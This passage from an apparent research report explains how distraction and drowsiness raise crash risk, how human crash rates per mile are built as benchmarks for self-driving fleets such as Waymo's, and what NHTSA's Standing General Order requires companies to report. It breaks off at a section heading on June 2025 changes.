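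Most of the 905 crashes were minor, although Virginia Tech called them "higher severity." The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity founded by the American Automobile Association, later reviewed the video for 701 of them. Its *Prevalence of Drowsy-Driving Crashes* (2018) reports that 69 percent were minor, generally too slight for a police report, and that none of the SHRP 2 crashes was fatal. Drivers under 25 had more than half of the crashes, compared with 23 percent nationally, because SHRP 2 recruited extra young and old drivers.

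With video, researchers don't need drivers to admit inattention, but someone still has to interpret the footage, with the same risk of hindsight as in the Indiana study. The SHRP 2 method reduces this problem because coders recorded whether specific activities took place within a six-second window and used the same window for ordinary driving. Some of the categories are still doubtful. Victor and colleagues point out that "talking or listening on a cell phone" included hanging up, which takes a hand and usually a glance. They left out "lost in thought" and "looked but did not see" because they considered them questionable, so the results provide little evidence about drivers who watch the road while thinking of something else.

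### From an odds ratio to a share of crashes

An *odds ratio* compares how common a factor is just before crashes with how common it is in ordinary driving. The SHRP 2 counts for talking on a handheld phone show how it works. They come from Young's *Talking on a Wireless Cellular Device While Driving*, which reproduced part of the 2016 analysis:

| Six-second clips | Talking on the phone | No secondary task |
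|---|---|---|
| Before a crash | 34 | 235 |
| Ordinary driving | 626 | 9,420 |

The odds of talking were 34 to 235 before a crash and 626 to 9,420 in ordinary driving. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2.2, the figure Dingus and colleagues published. Because crashes are rare, this means the risk of a crash at any moment is roughly 2.2 times as high while the driver is talking.

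An odds ratio does not give a factor's share of crashes, since that also depends on how often drivers do it. The *population attributable fraction* combines the two. If *p* is the proportion of driving time in which the factor is present, and *OR* is the odds ratio, the fraction is:

p(OR − 1) / (1 + p(OR − 1))

The formula follows from counting crashes. Suppose attentive drivers have one crash per 1,000 hours, a made-up rate that is far too high, and people drive for 200,000 hours. They are mildly distracted for half of that time, which doubles their risk. The 100,000 attentive hours produce 100 crashes and the 100,000 distracted hours produce 200. If everyone had paid attention throughout, there would have been 200 crashes instead of 300. Distraction therefore accounts for 100 of the 300 crashes, or 33 percent, which is what the formula gives for p = 0.5 and OR = 2.

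In this example, a distracted driver is involved in 200 of the 300 crashes. Distraction causes 100 of those 200, and the rest would have happened anyway. The same gap between involvement and cause appears in the SHRP 2 data. By Young's counts, drivers were doing a secondary task before about 71 percent of crashes, but also in 52 percent of clips of ordinary driving.

A severe distraction can cause fewer crashes in total than a milder one if it is rare. With p = 0.005 and OR = 10, the 199,000 attentive hours produce 199 crashes and the 1,000 distracted hours produce 10. Perfect attention would have prevented 9 of these 209 crashes, about 4 percent.

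NHTSA lists the odds ratios from the 2016 paper, along with the share of driving time that each activity took up. The last column applies the formula to them:

| Activity | Share of driving time | Odds ratio | Implied share of crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All handheld phone use | 6.4% | 3.6 | 14% |
| Texting | 1.9% | 6.1 | 9% |
| Talking on a handheld phone | 3.2% | 2.2 | 4% |
| Dialing | 0.1% | 12.2 | 1% |
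| Reaching for an object other than a phone | 1.1% | 9.1 | 8% |
| Looking at an object outside | 0.9% | 7.1 | 5% |

Dialing has the highest odds ratio in the table and the lowest share of crashes. Its odds ratio is also the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.6 to 26.4.

The case with p = 0.5 and OR = 2 is close to the overall result for distraction, which the researchers summarized in TheScienceBreaker's *Distractions and emotions* as double the risk of a crash for more than half of drivers' trips. NHTSA's economists reached a similar share from naturalistic data, 29 percent of crashes in 2019, and estimated that these crashes killed 10,546 people and injured 1.3 million. NHTSA says that distraction was "involved" in these crashes, but in its note on electronic devices it says that distraction "causes" them. So many of the filmed crashes included some distracting activity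 that the 29 percent makes sense only as an estimate of what distraction causes. The figure for deaths is weaker, because it assumes that distraction has the same share in fatal crashes as in all crashes, and SHRP 2 filmed no fatal ones.

The formula assumes that the factor causes the extra risk and that, without it, a driver would be as safe as the attentive drivers in the comparison. The second assumption can fail, for example when a driver who puts the phone down is still tired. The formula also assumes that the filmed drivers spend the same share of their driving time distracted or tired as drivers in general. Because one crash can have several causes, the shares for alcohol, distraction and fatigue overlap and cannot be added together.

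If the 29 to 33 percent figure is about right, a car that never looked away but otherwise drove as people do would prevent about three in ten crashes. To prevent many more, it would also have to avoid errors that attentive drivers make, such as taking a curve too fast or misjudging a gap.

### How far distraction itself is to blame

Drivers who use their phones may differ from other drivers, and they may use their phones at particular times, so some of the extra risk could have other causes.

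Comparison with model driving can overstate the risk of talking on the phone. Young found that in 18 of the 34 crashes that happened during a call, the driver was also doing something else, such as reaching for an object. The comparison group contained only drivers with no secondary task, so the odds ratio for talking included the effects of the other activities. Removing those 18 crashes, and the 92 clips of ordinary driving with an extra task, lowers the odds ratio from 2.2 to about 1.2. Leaving them in and allowing other tasks in the comparison group gives about 1.3. The first calculation uses only 16 crashes, so the true figure could easily be 1, which would mean no extra risk.

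Young also found that 68 percent of the talking drivers who crashed had made a driving error, such as cutting a corner, compared with about 9 percent of talking drivers in ordinary clips. Young treats these errors as a separate cause that should be removed, but if the phone call led to the error, removing it would also remove part of the phone's effect. Young replies that errors tended to begin before short tasks did, and that drivers who were talking were less likely to speed. This is more convincing for talking than for texting, where looking away from the road is an obvious way to cause an error.

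Other studies that compare drivers with themselves find a lower risk. *Crash Risk of Cell Phone Use While Driving*, a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, matched 566 SHRP 2 crashes to 1,749 stretches of normal driving by the same people at similar times and speeds and in similar weather. The odds ratio for texting was 2.2 (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 4.63), compared with 6.1 in the 2016 paper. When crashes in which another vehicle hit the driver from behind are excluded, NHTSA gives 2.5 for texting and 1.8 for any handheld phone use. If 1.8 is right, handheld phones account for about 5 percent of crashes rather than 14 percent. NHTSA's economists estimate 6 percent.

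Matching matters because some drivers crash much more than others. In the 100-Car study, NHTSA reported, 7 percent of drivers had no crash, near-crash or lesser incident, while the worst 7 percent had at least three crashes or minor collisions. If the drivers who crash most also use their phones most, comparing different drivers overstates the risk of phone use, because part of the difference comes from general recklessness.

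However, matching on speed may overstate the risk of using a phone. Some drivers slow down or leave a longer gap when they pick one up, which offsets part of the danger. Comparing them only with others at the same speed counts the risk of looking away but not the benefit of slowing down, and the population attributable fraction should be based on the net effect. But slowing down doesn't offset all of the danger, because texting is still linked to more crashes in every comparison.

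Results for phone conversations point in opposite directions. Victor and colleagues looked only at situations where a car was closing on another car ahead, and compared crashes and near-crashes with normal driving by the same driver. The odds ratio was 5.6 for texting but 0.1 for talking, meaning that the odds of a crash or near-crash were far lower when the driver was on a call. Such a strong protective effect is hard to believe, and its confidence interval is very wide, from 0.01 to 0.7. But the contrast with texting fits the way glances away from the road cause rear-end crashes, because a driver who is only talking can keep looking at the car ahead. Dingus reports in the slides *Naturalistic Driving Studies Fatigue Results* that hands-free calls were associated with only 2 of the 905 crashes.

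The evidence that looking away from the road is dangerous is much stronger than the evidence for any exact share of crashes attributed to distraction, because a modest correction to the odds ratio changes that share substantially. If the overall odds ratio for distraction were 1.5 instead of 2, the share would be 20 percent instead of 33 percent.

### Fatigue

A drowsy driver reacts more slowly, drifts within the lane and may have *microsleeps*, episodes of sleep that last a few seconds and that the driver may not notice. At 65 mph a car travels about 380 feet during a four-second microsleep. A sleeping driver does not look up partway through, as a driver reading a message might, so the car may leave the road or cross into oncoming traffic without braking.

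Police cannot test for drowsiness as they can for alcohol. A driver who was half asleep before a crash is usually wide awake afterward, may not want to admit it, and may not have realized it. If the driver was alone and died, nobody can report it. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety used the SHRP 2 video to measure drowsiness directly. Its researchers checked whether the driver's eyes were closed in each frame of the last three minutes before a crash, at 15 frames per second. They classified a driver as drowsy if the eyes were closed in at least 12 percent of frames. If three minutes of usable video were not available, they used the last minute.

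This rule leaves much less to the coder's judgment than looking for signs such as yawning. It misses some tired drivers. The researchers also dropped 204 of the 905 crashes, mostly because glare, sunglasses or poor video hid the driver's eyes. They found drowsiness in 62 of the remaining 701. By the rough rule for counts, the true share could be about 7 to 11 percent. Drowsiness was about three times as common in crashes after dark as in daylight.

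No SHRP 2 crash was fatal, so estimating deaths requires another method. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Drowsy Driving in Fatal Crashes, United States, 2017–2021* (2024) started with 20,292 drivers in crashes that NHTSA had investigated in depth. Investigators could not tell whether 41 percent of these drivers, and 83 percent of those who died, had been drowsy. The researchers built a statistical model of drowsiness from the drivers whose state was known, using the time of day, the type of road, the kind of crash, the driver's age and other details. They used the model to fill in the unknown cases ten times, so that the spread of the results would reflect the uncertainty, and applied it to every fatal U.S. crash involving a car or light truck.

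The result was that 17.6 percent of these fatal crashes involved a drowsy driver, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.9 to 23.4 percent. About 29,800 people died in them over five years. The three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Crashes studied | Share with a drowsy driver | Share of fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police reports, 2011–2015 | All police-reported crashes | 1.4% | 2.4% |
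| Eyelids on video | Filmed crashes, mostly minor | 8.8–9.5% | None filmed |
| Statistical model, 2017–2021 | Crashes with a vehicle towed | 5.9% | 17.6% |

The model's main weakness is its assumption that drivers whose state nobody could determine resemble drivers whose state was known. To test the model, the researchers hid the known answers for 40 percent of drivers and used it to estimate them. Over 100 trials, the average error in the share of drowsy drivers was 0.7 percentage points. That error is small, but the test covered only drivers whose state investigators had been able to establish, few of whom had died. The model could also underestimate the role of fatigue, because investigators recorded drowsiness only when a driver had been sleeping or dozing, not when lack of sleep had slowed someone who was awake.

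The model's figure measures how many drivers in fatal crashes were drowsy, not how many of the crashes drowsiness caused. Some evidence suggests that drowsiness did cause many of them. By the model's estimate, 14 percent of drivers in fatal crashes were drowsy, excluding those struck by another vehicle, compared with only 0.4 percent of the struck drivers. Struck drivers are a rough sample of everyone on the road, so drowsiness seems to be rare in normal driving and much more common among drivers who crash. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because the type of crash was an input to the model. Drowsiness also overlaps with alcohol. About a third of the drowsy drivers had been drinking, and 20 percent of drivers over the legal limit in most states were drowsy, compared with 11 percent of sober drivers. Even if every crash that involved both is attributed to alcohol alone, drowsy driving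 still accounts for about 11 percent of deaths.

Estimates of how much drowsiness raises the risk vary even more widely than those for phones. NHTSA reported an odds ratio of 38.7 from the 100-Car study, based on comparing drivers with themselves. Dingus gives 2.8 for the eyelid measure in SHRP 2, and Victor and colleagues found 2.7 in rear-end situations, with too few cases to rule out chance. The estimates probably differ partly because the studies define drowsiness differently. The eyelid measure picks up mild sleepiness, which Dingus found in about 6 percent of normal driving and which raises the risk modestly. Drivers who are actually falling asleep are much rarer and in far more danger.

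An odds ratio therefore has to be combined with the prevalence of the same condition. Combining the odds ratio of 38.7 with the 6 percent prevalence would attribute 69 percent of all crashes to drowsiness, although drowsiness was visible on camera in only about 10 percent of them. The matching odds ratio of 2.8 gives about 10 percent, which is probably still too high. If drowsy drivers were in 10 percent of crashes and 6 percent of normal driving, the excess is about 4 percentage points, and most of those crashes might have happened anyway. The odds ratio of 2.8 is higher than these percentages imply, presumably because it compares drowsy driving with model driving instead of with all other driving.

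NHTSA accepts that its police-based count is too low and cites estimates that drowsiness causes 2 to 20 percent of traffic deaths. No newer national estimate seems to have replaced the 2024 one. *Wake Up Call 2026 Update* (2026), from GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, still cites it, along with the SHRP 2 video.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety notes that people who sleep five or six hours, instead of seven to nine, have a measurably higher risk of a crash, and that much of the extra risk comes from crashes in which nobody fell asleep. In laboratory tests, people who have been awake for about 17 hours perform roughly as badly as people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 percent. After 24 hours, they do about as badly as people at 0.10 percent, above the 0.08 limit in most American states. CBS News' *More Colorado crashes caused by drowsy drivers* makes the same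 comparison for drivers who have lost four or more hours of sleep. Tired and drunk drivers who are equally impaired may still not crash equally often, since drunk drivers may also take more risks.

### Why warnings have little effect, and what machines add

In a 2020 survey that NHTSA cites, 96 percent of respondents said that texting or emailing while driving was very or extremely dangerous, but 34 percent had read a message while driving in the past month and 23 percent had typed one. More than half of those who talk on the phone while driving believe they drive just as well while doing so. Their experience seems to confirm this belief, since a glance away almost always ends harmlessly. Drivers also often underestimated how drowsy they were in a simulator study designed to make them drowsy.

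Drivers also have reasons to ignore warnings. They use their phones to relieve boredom and get things done, and they will not easily give up eating, changing the radio station or talking to passengers. Laws have had mixed effects. Among teenage drivers, bans on handheld phones were associated with fewer reported phone conversations, but texting bans were not associated with a similar drop in texting. NHTSA's trials of visible police enforcement backed by publicity reduced handheld phone use and look more promising, though police can watch only a limited number of drivers.

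Evidence conflicts on whether drivers are becoming more or less distracted. Cambridge Mobile Telematics' *Distracted driving fell 8.6% in 2024* estimates that drivers spent 1 minute and 56 seconds of each hour tapping their phone screens in 2024, the lowest since 2020, and that the decline prevented 105,000 crashes and 480 deaths. The company credits insurance programs that track driving, hands-free laws, public awareness and new technology in cars. But it sells such tracking, and drivers who let an insurer monitor them may not be typical. In the same year, NHTSA's roadside observers saw the share of drivers handling devices rise from 3.0 to 4.5 percent, but they watch only in daytime and count only what they can see through a window.

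Automatic emergency braking works without changing the driver's behavior. It monitors the road ahead with radar or a camera and brakes if the driver does not, so it can prevent a crash when the driver glances away just as the car in front slows down. IIHS has found that cars with both collision warning and automatic braking have about half as many police-reported rear-end crashes as the same models without them, a larger effect than any campaign against distraction has shown. As newer cars replace older ones, the human-driven cars that self-driving cars are compared with are also gradually becoming safer.

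The technology helps much less in the worst crashes involving tired drivers. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimates that nearly half of fatal crashes involving a drowsy driver are road departures, where there may be no vehicle ahead for the system to detect. Of the drivers who crossed the center line and hit an oncoming vehicle head-on, 45 percent were drowsy. Rumble strips along the shoulder and center line are a simple remedy, and NHTSA says they have proved effective against crashes linked to inattention.

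Driver monitoring is meant to restore the driver's attention instead. A camera tracks the driver's eyes and head, and an alarm sounds when the eyes have been off the road too long or begin to close. The time limit is hard to choose. With a one-second limit, the alarm would go off during proper checks over the shoulder, and drivers would learn to ignore it or turn it off. With a three-second limit, it would come too late for the driver in the earlier example, who had only half a second to spare. Monitoring is therefore better suited to stopping long glances and waking drowsy drivers than to preventing short, badly timed glances. There is also much less evidence that it reduces crashes than there is for automatic braking.

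## Working out how often human drivers crash per mile

A human benchmark requires a count of crashes and a count of miles, and the United States publishes both. The resulting crash rate varies several-fold depending on whether it is based on crashes or on the vehicles involved, whether it is adjusted for unreported crashes, and which streets and drivers it covers.

### Crashes or crashed vehicles

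American police reported 5,930,496 crashes involving 10,528,849 vehicles in 2022, according to *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023), a study by Waymo staff that uses only public data. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles that year, so there were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

The fair comparison for a self-driving fleet is 3.3, because a fleet's rate also counts vehicles. Waymo uses an example to show the error in using the lower figure. Two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, which is one crash in 200 miles. A self-driving car then drives 100 miles and collides with a car from outside its fleet, which is one crash in 100 miles. The self-driving car looks twice as dangerous, although every vehicle in the example crashed once in 100 miles.

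Scanlon and colleagues found this mistake in five earlier publications, including *Automated Vehicle Crash Rate Comparison Using Naturalistic Data* (Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, 2016), a study of Google's self-driving cars. The mistake is large because the vehicle rate is 78 percent higher than the crash rate. The vehicle rate has probably changed little since 2022. NHTSA's 2024 crash count, divided by that year's 3.29 trillion miles, again gives 1.9 crashes per million miles. If each crash involved as many vehicles as in 2022, that would again be 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

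A rate of 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles is about one crash every 300,000 miles. Someone who drives 15,000 miles a year would average about 20 years between such crashes. At that mileage, a driver of average risk has about a 60 percent chance of going ten years without one, so a crash-free ten-year record is weak evidence of being better than average.

Miles per crash is easy to picture but misleading in comparisons. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations for studies of this kind, gives an example. One fleet drives 1 million miles per crash where people drive 750,000, and another drives 500,000 where people drive 250,000. Both fleets drive 250,000 more miles per crash than people, but the first has 25 percent fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50 percent fewer.

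Another option is to count injured people per mile, but this rate falls as a fleet grows, even if its driving has not improved. A larger fleet's cars collide with each other more often, and the people injured in each such crash are counted once against the miles of two fleet cars. The federal crash reports for self-driving cars also give only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people hurt.

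### Crashes that nobody reported

The 3.3 figure leaves out every crash that police did not record. The standard estimate of what is missing comes from Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, the NHTSA report that also estimated the cost of distraction:

| Type of crash, 2019 | Reported to police | Not reported | Share unreported | Multiplier |
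|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage only | 4,390,169 | 6,503,550 | 59.7% | 2.48 |
| Injury | 2,223,724 | 1,042,663 | 31.9% | 1.47 |
| Fatal | 33,621 | 0 | 0% | 1.00 |

The multiplier is the total number of crashes divided by the number reported. If 32 percent of injury crashes are missing from police records, police have recorded 68 out of every 100, so the multiplier is 100 divided by 68, or about 1.47. Multiplying by 1.32 instead would recover only about two-thirds of the missing crashes.

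Waymo's page gives the share of property-damage crashes that go unreported as 60 percent in one place and 69.7 percent in another, citing Blincoe and colleagues for both. Their table has 59.7 percent, so 69.7 is presumably a typing error. Using 69.7 percent would raise the multiplier from 2.48 to 3.30. This figure does not affect Waymo's main results, which cover only crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment.

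The estimates in the 2023 report draw on a telephone survey from late 2009 and early 2010, in which interviewers spoke to about 2,300 households that had been in a crash in the previous year. The researchers combined the answers with police and insurance records. They kept the old rates for the 2023 report, but added injured passengers whom the interviewers had not asked about in detail. Nobody knows whether drivers now call the police more or less often than in 2010, or whether people in San Francisco do so as often as people in Phoenix.

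Most of the injuries missing from police records are minor. By the same estimate, police miss 34 percent of people with minor injuries, 27 percent of those with moderate injuries, 6 percent of those with serious injuries and none of those with worse injuries. This is a reason not to apply the factor of 1.47 to serious crashes, and Waymo doesn't. But when San Francisco's health department compared hospital records with police files, it found no police report for 39 percent of severely injured vehicle occupants, 28 percent of pedestrians and 33 percent of cyclists. The department counted any visit to a trauma center as "severe", so its results are not directly comparable with the national 6 percent. They still suggest that an uncorrected benchmark for serious injuries in San Francisco is too low, which makes human drivers there look safer than they are.

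For minor crashes, the correction for unreported crashes can change whether a self-driving fleet appears to crash more or less often than people. Blanco and colleagues used SHRP 2 video instead of a telephone survey and estimated that 84 percent of property-damage crashes costly enough to report never reached the police. Scanlon and colleagues calculated the national rate of crashes with any damage or injury for cars and light trucks off the freeway. It is 8.9 per million miles with the Blincoe correction and 19.8 with the Blanco correction. A fleet with 12 such crashes per million miles would be 34 percent above the first rate and 39 percent below the second. Scanlon and colleagues consider the benchmark for these crashes the most uncertain they calculated, and they recommend using more severe crashes where possible.

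Airbag deployments are a good choice because they appear in both kinds of record and few drivers can hide one. Waymo does not correct for unreported airbag crashes because no estimate of them exists. The sample is smaller, though. Nationally, 0.97 cars and light trucks are involved in airbag crashes per million miles, about a quarter of the number in police-reported crashes.

IIHS reduced the self-driving fleet's crash count instead of adjusting the human count. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written account of each self-driving crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a well-known company's name. They kept a crash only if at least two of the three agreed that a reasonable person would have, which left 22 percent of 736 crashes. Their judgment is subjective, and they say that reading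 every account will become impractical as the number of crashes grows. If real drivers are less conscientious than a reasonable person, the method is also slightly biased against the self-driving cars, because police files will lack some human crashes of a kind that the researchers counted against the fleet.

The definition of a police-reported crash also varies by state. Arizona requires a report at $300 of damage, Georgia at $500 and California at $1,000, while Pennsylvania requires one when a vehicle needs towing. A $700 dent should produce a report in Phoenix but not in San Francisco. California's police forces also do not have to send the state their reports of crashes without injuries. In the state's data, 68 percent of the crashed vehicles in San Francisco were in injury crashes, compared with 29 percent nationally. If San Francisco had the national share, its rate would be about 13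 per million miles instead of 5.9. Crashes in a dense city full of pedestrians probably do injure people more often, so 13 is probably too high, but 5.9 is almost certainly too low.

### Matching the streets, the vehicles and the city

Waymo's taxis did not use freeways in the years that most studies cover, and they are passenger cars. A national rate that includes freeways, heavy trucks and motorcycles is a poor match for them. Scanlon and colleagues removed these one at a time, and got the following rates of police-reported crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022:

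| Area | All vehicles, all roads | Cars and light trucks, all roads | Cars and light trucks, no freeways |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.29 | 3.43 | 4.10 |
| Maricopa County (Phoenix) | 3.91 | 3.93 | 4.31 |
| San Francisco | 4.24 | 4.39 | 5.86 |
| Los Angeles County | 2.63 | 2.81 | 3.39 |

Road type matters more than vehicle type. Nationally, freeways carried 24 percent of car and light-truck miles but had only 9 percent of the crashed vehicles, since they have no junctions, pedestrians or oncoming traffic. Including freeways in the benchmark lowers the human crash rate by counting safer miles that the taxis did not drive. As Waymo moves onto freeways, it will need a separate benchmark for them. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues calculated the first freeway benchmarks in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* and found 2.4 injury crashes per million miles in Atlanta but only 0.7 in Phoenix.

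The city makes a larger difference still. On ordinary streets, San Francisco had 3.98 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles, 3.3 times the national rate of 1.21. (The text of the 2023 study calls this "330% higher," but 3.3 times as high is 230 percent higher.)

Risk also varies within a city, and taxis spend more time downtown than most private cars do. Suppose people in some city drive 10 percent of their miles downtown, where they have 8 crashes per million miles, and 90 percent in the suburbs, where they have 2. Their average is 2.6. A taxi fleet that drives 60 percent of its miles downtown and has 4 crashes per million miles is safer than these people, even though its rate is higher than their average. If they split their miles as the fleet does, they would have 5.6 crashes per million.

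*Dynamic Benchmarks*, by Chen and colleagues, describes how to make this adjustment with real data. The method divides a city into small cells, works out the human crash rate in each, and averages the rates according to how many miles the self-driving fleet drove there. Waymo now uses it for all its published comparisons. For injury crashes in San Francisco, the steps add up as follows:

| Benchmark for cars and light trucks off the freeway | Injury crashes per million miles |
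|---|---|
| United States, police records only | 1.21 |
| United States, with unreported crashes added | 1.76 |
| San Francisco, with unreported crashes added | 5.82 |
| San Francisco, weighted by where Waymo drives | 6.71 |

The final benchmark is more than five times the first. Each step has a good justification, but each also raises the human crash rate and so makes Waymo look better, which is a reason to check them one by one. Moving from national to city data is by far the largest step and the easiest to defend, since driving in rural Kansas is a poor comparison for a San Francisco taxi. Weighting by location adds only about 15 percent, and part of that may come from newer crash data.

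The San Francisco rate comes from 3,426 crashed vehicles, so by the rough rule for counts, chance could make it wrong by about 3 percent. Confidence intervals cover only this small error, while the correction for unreported crashes alone adds 47 percent to the rate.

Combining cities also complicates the comparison. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes across all its cities is 3.77 per million miles. San Francisco accounts for 30 percent of the miles behind that number but 54 percent of the crashes that average drivers would have had over those miles. If the fleet grows faster in Phoenix, where the benchmark is 1.95, the combined benchmark will fall without any change in how people drive. A change in a company's overall percentage from one year to the next may therefore come from its mix of cities, so it is safer to compare the figures for each city.

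Local, road-matched benchmarks are now accepted good practice. The fifteen RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) recommendations came out of a January 2024 meeting in Washington of researchers from Waymo, Cruise, IIHS, insurers and universities. Most are familiar rules of careful research, such as citing every data source, publishing the limitations and not assuming that a good record in minor crashes extends to severe ones. Under the most distinctive one, researchers who cannot tell which assumption is right should test several or choose the one that makes the self-driving fleet look worse. For example, researchers in one Waymo study treated a crash as police-reported if the company did not know whether police were investigating.

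Waymo's claim that its method follows the RAVE checklist is a self-assessment, and Waymo employees helped write the checklist. Outsiders can repeat the calculation, because Waymo publishes its miles and the human crash counts for each cell. Agreement on the recommendations also does not guarantee a valid comparison. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that dividing crashes by miles solves only one problem, and that the result still depends on how researchers build the benchmark.

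Some differences remain even after careful matching:

- *Time of day.* Crash rates are higher late at night, but the public mileage data for streets are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for the hour. If its taxis drive a larger share of their miles at night than private cars do, the human benchmark is too low. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, do examine time for deaths.
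- *Towing.* Tow-away crashes look like an objective measure, but a company may tow a self-driving car because a light knock has damaged a sensor, while a person would drive home with the same dent.
- *Empty cars.* A human-driven car always contains someone who can be hurt, and a driverless taxi between trips does not. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) lists this among the pitfalls of the data. Airbags avoid most of the problem, because Waymo's deploy whether or not anyone is inside.
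- *Crashes without contact.* Police files do not list a vehicle that nothing touched, so Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its own car. If an SUV going round a stopped Waymo hits a truck instead, the crash does not count. The rule is the same for both sides, but it hides any tendency of self-driving cars to provoke crashes between other people.
- *The year.* States publish crash data months or years late. If researchers compare today's self-driving cars with drivers from 2022, they miss any improvement since then in the cars people drive.

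### Which human driver

Every benchmark so far describes the average driver, including drunk and drowsy driving. That average is the right comparison for finding out whether crashes would fall if self-driving cars took over a typical share of today's driving. That question matters most to a safety agency, and researchers asked it about airbags and electronic stability control. But self-driving taxis do not replace a typical share of driving. Some passengers would otherwise have driven home drunk, and others would have ridden with a sober professional, so the real effect depends on whose driving the taxis replace.

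Many people would set a higher bar, because they do not drink and drive and want a machine that is better than more than just drunk drivers. In its own testing, Waymo uses a model called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), which represents a driver who is sober and already looking at the hazard when it appears. Engineers can simulate how this driver would respond to a car pulling out and compare the software's response. They cannot turn the model into a crash rate, because a driver may be attentive at one junction and distracted at the next, and nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Counting only sober drivers would be simpler, but local data on how many miles people drive drunk are also lacking.

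National data still allow a rough estimate. Blincoe and colleagues attribute 33 percent of deaths in 2019 to alcohol but only 8 percent of injuries, so excluding drunk driving would lower the benchmark for deaths by a third and barely change the one for injuries. They attribute about 29 percent of injuries to distraction. If the two causes are independent, removing both would leave 0.92 × 0.71, or about 65 percent, of today's injuries.

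That would put the sober, attentive driver about 35 percent below the average. The true gap is probably smaller for one careful driver on today's roads, who can still be hit by someone drunk or texting. But the estimate leaves out fatigue and speeding, which could make the gap larger. So a fleet with 20 percent fewer injury crashes than average might still be worse than a careful driver, while one with 80 percent fewer would almost certainly be better.

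Drivers of new cars are another possible reference, since anyone deciding between a taxi and a new car would want to know how often such drivers crash. Swiss Re, an insurance company working with Waymo, compared liability claims against Waymo with claims against drivers in general and against drivers of the latest models (2018 to 2021). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) restates Swiss Re's finding that Waymo had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims than drivers in general and 86 percent fewer than drivers of new cars. Waymo therefore had 12 percent of the first group's claim rate and 14 percent of the second's, so drivers of new cars had about 12/14, or 86 percent, of the average rate. The same calculation for injury claims gives 80 percent.

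Because the published percentages are rounded, the advantage of new cars could be 7 to 21 percent for property damage and 10 to 29 percent for injuries. It also reflects who owns the cars, since people who can afford a new car may drive differently. Public crash data cannot replace these figures, because official mileage is not split by the age of the car and insurers do not publish their claims records.

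Taxi and ride-hail drivers are the closest match to a robotaxi, since they work the same streets at similar hours, waiting for passengers and pulling over to drop them off, but data on them are again a problem. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* describes a University of Michigan study, done with General Motors and Virginia Tech, of 5.6 million miles driven by human ride-hail drivers. Cruise, the driverless-taxi company that General Motors owned, used the result as the benchmark for its own cars. The drivers had 64.9 crashes per million miles in San Francisco. Scanlon and colleagues estimated the rate for all drivers there at between 10.5 and 17.6, even after adding unreported crashes.

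Ride-hail drivers are unlikely to be four to six times as dangerous as everyone else. The study probably picked up minor contacts that other sources miss, and its threshold for a crash is unclear. A company could look very safe against the study's figure of 64.9 if it used a stricter definition for its own crashes. Chen and Shladover used a different source in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) to compare Uber drivers with self-driving cars in San Francisco. But Waymo is right that no public source gives crashes and miles for ride-hail drivers at every level of severity.

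Lawmakers have mostly chosen a careful driver, rather than an average one, as the benchmark. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers," and for safer roads overall. British courts apply a similar test for careless and dangerous driving, but they judge one person's conduct on one occasion, which doesn't require a crash rate. A regulator judging a whole fleet needs a rate, and the Act does not supply one. The regulator could reduce the average rate by some percentage, such as the rough 35 percent given above, or test the software in individual situations instead.

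The United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping, which covers cars that drive themselves on motorways, uses the second approach. It requires the system not to cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and it describes a skilled driver with a fixed reaction time and braking force to help decide which ones are preventable. Like Waymo's NIEON model, this comparison applies to one situation at a time. A car could match the skilled driver in every test and still crash more often than people do if it got into dangerous situations more often.

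## Counting the crashes and miles of self-driving cars

Calculating a self-driving fleet's crash rate requires counts of crashes and miles, as the human benchmark does. In the United States, the crash counts come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA. The companies also supply the mileage, and only Waymo has published enough of it for outsiders to calculate a rate.

### What companies must report

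NHTSA issued its Standing General Order (SGO) in June 2021 to look for defects. Until then, the agency had only limited and inconsistent ways of learning promptly about crashes, according to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The order applies to companies that NHTSA names (106 in 2026), not to private owners.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version now in force, defines a crash as any physical impact with a road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The order covers crashes in which the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a test driver who takes over and hits a post 20 seconds later has had a reportable crash. It can also cover a self-driving car that touched nothing, if someone alleges that its braking or steering contributed to a collision between others.

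A company must report a crash once it has "notice" of it from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. NHTSA can seek penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Companies have five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, an airbag deployed, or a tow truck removed a vehicle. They report less serious crashes by the 15th of the following month, but only if one of these conditions holds:

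- The damage probably exceeds $1,000.
- The self-driving car was the only vehicle involved.
- The self-driving car struck another vehicle or an object.

The rules are looser for driver assistance (Level 2), where companies do not have to report tow-aways or minor damage.

### What changed in June 2025

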